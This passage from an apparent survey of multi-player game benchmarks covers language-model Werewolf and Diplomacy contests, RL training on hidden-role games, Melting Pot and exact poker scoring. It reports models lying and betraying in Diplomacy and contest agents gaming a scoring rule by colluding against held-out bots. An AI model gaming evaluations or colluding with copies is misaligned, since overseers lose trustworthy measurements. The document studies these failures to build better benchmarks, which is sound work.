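Game Arena's Werewolf contest is much larger, with eight models and 31,472 games. Each game has two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer, and a Doctor. Each night, the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor can protect one player from the werewolves. During the day, the players debate and vote on whom to exile. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

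The researchers first had to change the rules. In a trial where Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. They were almost unbeatable if the Seer revealed itself immediately and the Doctor protected it every night. The researchers barred the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, stopped exiles after tied votes and made some smaller changes, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%. Under the old rules, the contest would have partly measured which models knew this plan.

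Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used self-play for this test because computing an exact equilibrium is infeasible. The 57% therefore measures how one model plays. A stronger model might find another plan that unbalances the game again.

Unlike Patel's contest, this one mixed different models within a team, so a model could win because of its role or its teammates. The researchers calculated each model's win rate in each role and gave more weight to the roles that best separated the models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5 mini last among the eight, which were leading models in February 2026. Elo and two voting rules produced the same ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

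The number of games also matters. The full set of results contained no rock-paper-scissors cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, so a smaller contest could have produced cycles that were only noise. Patel's contest had only 386 games, although each one probably gives more information about the two models involved because each model fills a whole team.

The researchers also tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of models as teammates, but the results were inconclusive. They suggested missing data as a possible cause, because about 48% of the 756 comparisons between pairs were empty. But 336 of those had to be empty, because a model cannot be on both sides of a comparison. Only 32 of the other 420 were empty, so missing data is probably not the main problem.

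Swapping out one team member at a time gave clearer results. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's expected win rate in every role. This is evidence that Gemini 3 Pro Preview works well with unfamiliar teammates, an ability that a contest between teams of copies cannot test.

Win rates don't separate skill with language from skill at strategy. In Werewolf, a Seer may fail because it reasons badly or explains itself badly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how accurately each model voted, but the scores were almost the same because players tend to agree on a target during the discussion and then vote together. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measures the effect of language more directly by having every player in seven-player Werewolf games rate the others' reliability from 1 to 10 after each day. Researchers can then examine how a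 way of speaking affects trust, separately from who wins.

### Training a model on wins and losses

He and colleagues asked whether a small model could learn to play from winning. They used six hidden-role games with four to six players in two teams. In Undercover, for example, four players get the same secret word, say "vacuum cleaner", and two get a related one, say "lawn mower". Players see only their own word. They take turns describing it without naming it, then vote someone out.

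The model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters. It first learned to imitate three stronger models from their turns in 292 games they had won. It then trained with reinforcement learning on three of the six games, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of its earlier self against the larger Gemma-3-27B. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, apart from a penalty for unreadable moves. In the final test, the model controlled a whole team in 720 fixed deals, half of them from the three games it had not trained on.

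| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in trained games | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 rounds of reinforcement | 86% | 45% |

The improvement in the trained games is solid, since a second run reached the same level. The 54% in held-out games is less reliable, because the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on those games. The second run won 38% of held-out games after the same amount of training, and ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 46%. The usual gain in held-out games is therefore probably closer to 7 percentage points than 16.

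Most of the lasting improvement came from coordination. In Werewolf, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 before reinforcement, and they won 36 of those 37. Some of this coordination was crude. After 180 rounds, 43% of the model's speeches nearly repeated an earlier one, up from 19%. Majority players copied their teammates to align their votes, while hidden players copied their opponents to blend in. The model won more often, but an AI judge found it less believable.

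The hidden players' gains also depended on the opponent.

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 rounds of reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, against an unfamiliar model | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side, against an unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made hidden players accuse innocent players more often and tell fewer outright lies. This worked against Gemma but gave no advantage against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced. A best-response calculation could have exposed such a weakness in a small poker game, but finding it here required trying another opponent.

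The training helped little in the kinds of games equilibrium researchers study. He and colleagues also rated the model in 17 competitive games. Its gains came from hidden-role games, while its results in bluffing games and games with simple payoff tables did not change significantly.

### Every seat for itself

In Diplomacy, unlike Werewolf, each player competes alone. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports a contest between language models in which, according to the organisers, the most successful models lied to and betrayed other players. Such a contest tests negotiation and shifting alliances, which two-sided games leave out. But line-ups are hard to control, because seven models can take the seven countries in 5,040 ways and each game involves long negotiations.

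In *Elimination Game*, a contest by the independent developer lechmazur, players form alliances and vote someone out each round until two remain. The eliminated players then act as a jury and choose the winner. A player who betrays an ally may later need that ally's vote, so reputation matters even within a single game. The jury's votes are easy to count, but they are the opinions of AI models that can no longer win, and other organisers chose games in order to avoid AI judges.

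In poker without conversation, researchers don't have to separate language from strategy, but luck affects the results more. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention PokerBattle, an online contest in 2025 in which nine language models played about 3,800 hands of no-limit hold'em. If luck mattered as much as in Pluribus's first match, a score not corrected for luck would have a 95% margin of error of about 24 big blinds per hundred hands, five times Pluribus's advantage over the professionals. In Game Arena's poker contest, each model played about 180,000 hands, but with only two players at the table.

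## What would a wider set of benchmarks need to contain?

Most of the games a wider set of benchmarks needs are already implemented. Researchers would mainly have to agree on which games to use, write faster scoring software for games with more than two players, and supply opponents the agents did not train with.

### Choosing games by structure

A benchmark gains little from two games that are difficult for the same reason, so the table lists candidate games by what they test, with the number of players in brackets.

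| What the game tests | Small candidate | Larger candidate | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum play that nearly splits into pairs | Leduc poker (3) | no-limit hold'em (6) | OpenSpiel |
| Coalitions, and points that move between opponents | Offense-Defense (3), the voting game (3) | Diplomacy without talking (7) | not in OpenSpiel |
| Teammates with separate private information | Tiny Bridge (4) | bridge (4), Dou Dizhu (3) | OpenSpiel |
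| Several equilibria | Tiny Hanabi (2–10) | Allelopathic Harvest (16) | OpenSpiel; Melting Pot |
| Communication | Colored Trails (3) | negotiation in ordinary language | OpenSpiel; Concordia |

Offense-Defense and the voting game have only eight outcomes each, so anyone can add them in a few lines of code. In Colored Trails, players negotiate over chips that they need to cross a coloured grid. Their offers are ordinary moves in the game, so they are easier to analyse than free conversation. Melting Pot and Concordia are test suites described below.

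A benchmark can also change one property of a game and leave the rest unchanged. Li and Huang did this by adding a rake, a share of the pot that the house keeps, to three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker. The cards, the betting and the number of players stay the same, but the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. If a method works without the rake and fails with it, the method probably relied partly on the constant sum.

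### Changing only the number of players

We can learn little about the effect of player count by comparing two-player chess with seven-player Diplomacy, because the games differ in many other ways. Kuhn poker allows a cleaner comparison, but Li and Huang's tests with three to six players increased the size of the deck along with the number of players.

A deck of seven cards for every version would remove this difference. The formulas for Kuhn poker then give these sizes:

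| Players | Deals | Information sets | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 28 | 210 |
| 3 | 210 | 84 | 2,730 |
| 4 | 840 | 224 | 27,720 |
| 5 | 2,520 | 560 | 204,120 |
| 6 | 5,040 | 1,344 | 972,720 |

The largest version is the six-player game that takes about half a minute to score exactly, so all five are practical.

Adding players also changes the size of a bet relative to the pot and the range of payoffs. Every player antes one chip, so a one-chip bet is half the pot with two players and a sixth of it with six. A second series of games could shrink the antes to keep the pot at two chips. The difference between the best and worst results grows from 4 chips with two players to 12 with six. A Nash gap of 0.012 chips is 0.3% of the first range and 0.1% of the second, so studies should report the gap both in chips and as a percentage of the payoff range.

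Adding players also makes a game larger, and a method may fail only because of the size. One control is to let a single program play two seats of three-player Kuhn poker, seeing both cards and adding up both payoffs. The deals and endings stay the same, but the game now has two decision-makers with opposed interests, so the two-player guarantees apply. If a method learns this version well and the ordinary version badly, size is an unlikely explanation.

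Goofspiel would be a good second family, since OpenSpiel supports it with two to ten players. A result that holds in both families is less likely to be specific to poker.

### Games of medium size

Games as small as Kuhn poker don't show how well a method handles situations that didn't come up in training, so Rudolph and colleagues built exact scoring for five larger games, all of them for two players.

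One of them, Liar's Dice, would extend well to three. Each claim must be higher than the last, so a set of claims can occur in only one order. With *B* possible claims there are 2<sup>*B*</sup> bidding histories. In Rudolph and colleagues' version, two players have two five-sided dice each. That allows 20 claims and 15 different private rolls, and 2<sup>20</sup> × 15 gives the 15.7 million information sets that they report. If each player has one six-sided die instead, the same calculation gives a family of games:

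| Players | Possible claims | Information sets | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24,576 | 147,456 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.6 million | 57 million |
| 4 | 24 | 101 million | 22 billion |

The three-player game has about a quarter as many positions as the two-player version that Rudolph and colleagues' software scores in under two minutes. Exact scoring should therefore be feasible, but someone would have to write the code, because OpenSpiel's Liar's Dice supports only two players. The rules would also have to specify what the third player receives when the other two settle a challenge. If the loser gives one point to each of the others, the game stays zero-sum.

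For six-player hold'em or Diplomacy, researchers have to rely on matches.

### Playing with strangers in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a suite of simple video games from DeepMind, is the main precedent for testing agents with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first version, which had games for two to sixteen players, most for around eight. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

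Researchers can train their agents in a game by any method and for as long as they like. In the test, the agents play the same game, without retraining, alongside bots they have never encountered. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents only.

In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents outnumber the bots, which shows whether the agents still cooperate when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In "visitor" scenarios, the bots are in the majority, and the agents have to adapt to the bots' behavior.

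In Allelopathic Harvest, fitting in can require accepting a convention that favours other players. Sixteen players replant and eat berries of three colours, and a berry ripens faster the more berries of its colour there are. A field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. Everyone therefore gains from agreeing on a colour, but half the players get double points for red berries and half for green. In one scenario, four tested agents who prefer red join twelve bots who plant green. The agents do best by accepting green, just as a player in the voting game does best by joining the majority.

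The bots are trained separately. Developers rewarded networks for particular events in the game and then combined the resulting behaviours with short scripts. In Clean Up, a game about sharing a common chore, one bot cleans only while other players are cleaning. Such bots give a scenario a definite purpose, but they limit the test to kinds of behaviour the developers thought of.

The payoffs were hard to turn into comparable scores. Agapiou and colleagues set the worst agent's result in each scenario to 0 and the best to 1. The reference agents included one that acted at random and one that had trained on the test scenario. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent got a high score, although none of them had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored best because it stayed out of the competent bots' way. A benchmark should also include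 the raw payoffs so that readers can notice such cases.

### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 that tested this design on four games, with 7, 8, 9 and 16 players. In the final phase, 23 teams entered agents, which played 51 scenarios that the teams could not access. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

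The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each game instead of learning, including a way to tell its own agents from the bots. Because only the tested agents' payoffs counted, an entry could win by having its agents favor each other over the bots. In one video from the contest, two tested agents eliminate the only bot and then divide its territory. Teams with high scores often left the bots with low scores, and this pattern was strongest among the hand-written entries.

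The top two teams also did very well in some games and badly in others, which the overall average concealed. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking the teams separately in each game would have revealed this, and that they should have used several measures of social welfare. They also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the practice ones too closely. The schedule may have added to this problem, because for ten days teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and adjust their agents.

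Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*, using a statistical model that estimates each entry's abilities from its scores and from labels for what each scenario demands, such as following a convention. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, while some lower-ranked entries cooperated better. These estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need to be more complete and overlap less. Even so, the estimates agree with what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the videos and in the bots' payoffs.

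Held-out opponents prevent an agent from overfitting by memorising the bots it will face, but its developer can still exploit the scoring rule. The remedy is to report the bots' payoffs next to the agents', with a separate result for each game. Bots also become less useful once developers know them, so organisers need to keep making new ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 successor contest that kept the hidden scenarios but used language-model agents, which interact through text in Concordia.

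### Copies and coalitions

Besides using bots made by someone else, researchers can create unfamiliar opponents by running the same training method several times with different random seeds and seating agents from different runs together. This test revealed the clash between the two DORA programs in Diplomacy. Ten runs of a three-player game give 1,000 line-ups, and if the game is small, researchers can calculate each line-up's average payoffs exactly instead of playing matches.

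Neither test includes opponents who work together against the agent. Computing the best attack is hard when colluders can't see each other's hands, but a benchmark can fix the agent's strategy and let a single attacker play both other seats and see both hands. In a zero-sum game, computing that attacker's best response then gives the most the agent could lose. Real colluders may know less than this attacker, so the result is a guaranteed upper limit on the damage they can do, though a high limit may only reflect the attacker's extra information.

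### A worked entry for three-player Leduc

A complete entry should state how the researchers chose the strategy they report. In the first set of 64 two-player Leduc games, Li and Huang solved 57 by choosing the checkpoint with the lowest certificate (their limit on the Nash gap), but only 49 by choosing on regret alone. Choosing a checkpoint at random would have solved about 35% of the games on average. Before testing further games, they wrote down the methods, selection rules and success threshold, which removed the temptation to change them afterwards.

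The next table applies such a standard to PDCFR⁺, the method with the smallest known gap in three-player Leduc. The first rows give the published figures, and the last four list measurements that a complete entry would include but the study's results table does not.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Game | three-player Leduc, 8 cards (4 ranks, 2 suits), 25,800 information sets |
| Method | PDCFR⁺, players updating in turn, round *t* weighted by *t*<sup>5</sup> |
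| Tuning | settings chosen on ten two-player Leduc games |
| Training | 65,536 rounds, one run from a fixed start |
| Selection rule | lowest exact Nash gap among 64 checkpoints |
| Evaluation budget | 64 exact gaps, or 192 best responses |
| Nash gap of the selected strategy | 0.00000117, at round 59,392 |
| Nash gap of the final strategy | about 0.00000135 |
| Certificate for the final strategy | 0.00000326 |
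| Code | public |
| Each player's gain and payoff, by seat | to be measured; the gains add up to at most 0.0000035 |
| Results from other starting points | to be measured |
| Largest loss when runs are mixed | to be measured |
| Most that two players sharing cards can win | to be measured |

The selection rule makes little difference here, since the final strategy is almost as good as the selected one. Readers can tell this only because both figures are available.

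The missing rows matter more, because neither the Nash gap nor the certificate shows what happens when the strategies come from different runs or when two opponents work together.

The tuning row helps readers compare methods that need different preparation. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, training the network for games such as Leduc took about ten hours on one processor, and an entry for that method should include this time. In the same study, a network trained on one range of payoffs in a small table game no longer reached an equilibrium when the payoffs came from another range, so an entry should also state whether the method was trained on the game used to score it.

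No field gives the distance to an exact equilibrium, because none is known for this game. The study describes a method that would certainly find one, but it requires listing all of each player's complete plans, about 10<sup>472</sup> per player.

For a game judged by matches, the entry would report the number of matches, the line-ups, the seating orders and the margins of error instead of the exact gaps. It would also include the opponents' payoffs.

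### Cost, fragmentation and the headline number

The most obvious objection is computing time, which is a concern mainly for the large games. At about a fifth of a second per round, a run of 65,536 rounds in three-player Leduc takes at least three and a half hours. Ten runs would take a day and a half or more on one processor, and calculating the payoffs of all 1,000 line-ups would add only a few minutes. The total is a tiny fraction of the 345,000 hours that Rudolph and colleagues used for two-player games.

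Melting Pot requires far more computation. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated the training three times per game. In the contest, a full evaluation took 4,080 games per entry (51 scenarios with 80 repetitions each), though Tešić and colleagues mention that eight weaker entries played only 20 repetitions. Few research groups could afford to run the whole suite for every paper. A sensible division would require everyone to run the small games and leave the large ones to occasional contests with shared funding.

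A wide choice of games also lets each study pick different ones. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, tests a way for agents to communicate on four Melting Pot scenarios, but it leaves out the unfamiliar bots and gives all players the sum of their rewards, which makes each game fully cooperative. That suits its question about cooperation, but its scores aren't comparable with Melting Pot's own results. A short compulsory list with fixed rules would limit the problem. Three-player Leduc, Offense-Defense, Tiny Hanabi and the five versions of Kuhn poker would be enough to begin with, and all are small enough to score exactly.

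The hardest objection to answer is that readers want one number. Agapiou and colleagues chose a single main score because it is clear and lets people compare algorithms. They also point out that many reasonable alternatives fail in some games of a varied suite. For example, the players' total payoff is always zero in a zero-sum game. If many measures are published, researchers may also emphasise whichever one makes their method look best.

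Choosing one main score for each game in advance would reduce that risk. The score could be the Nash gap in three-player Leduc, the loss to a joint attack in Offense-Defense, and the average payoff across mixed runs in Tiny Hanabi. An overall ranking could still combine the games, but the separate results should appear beside it.
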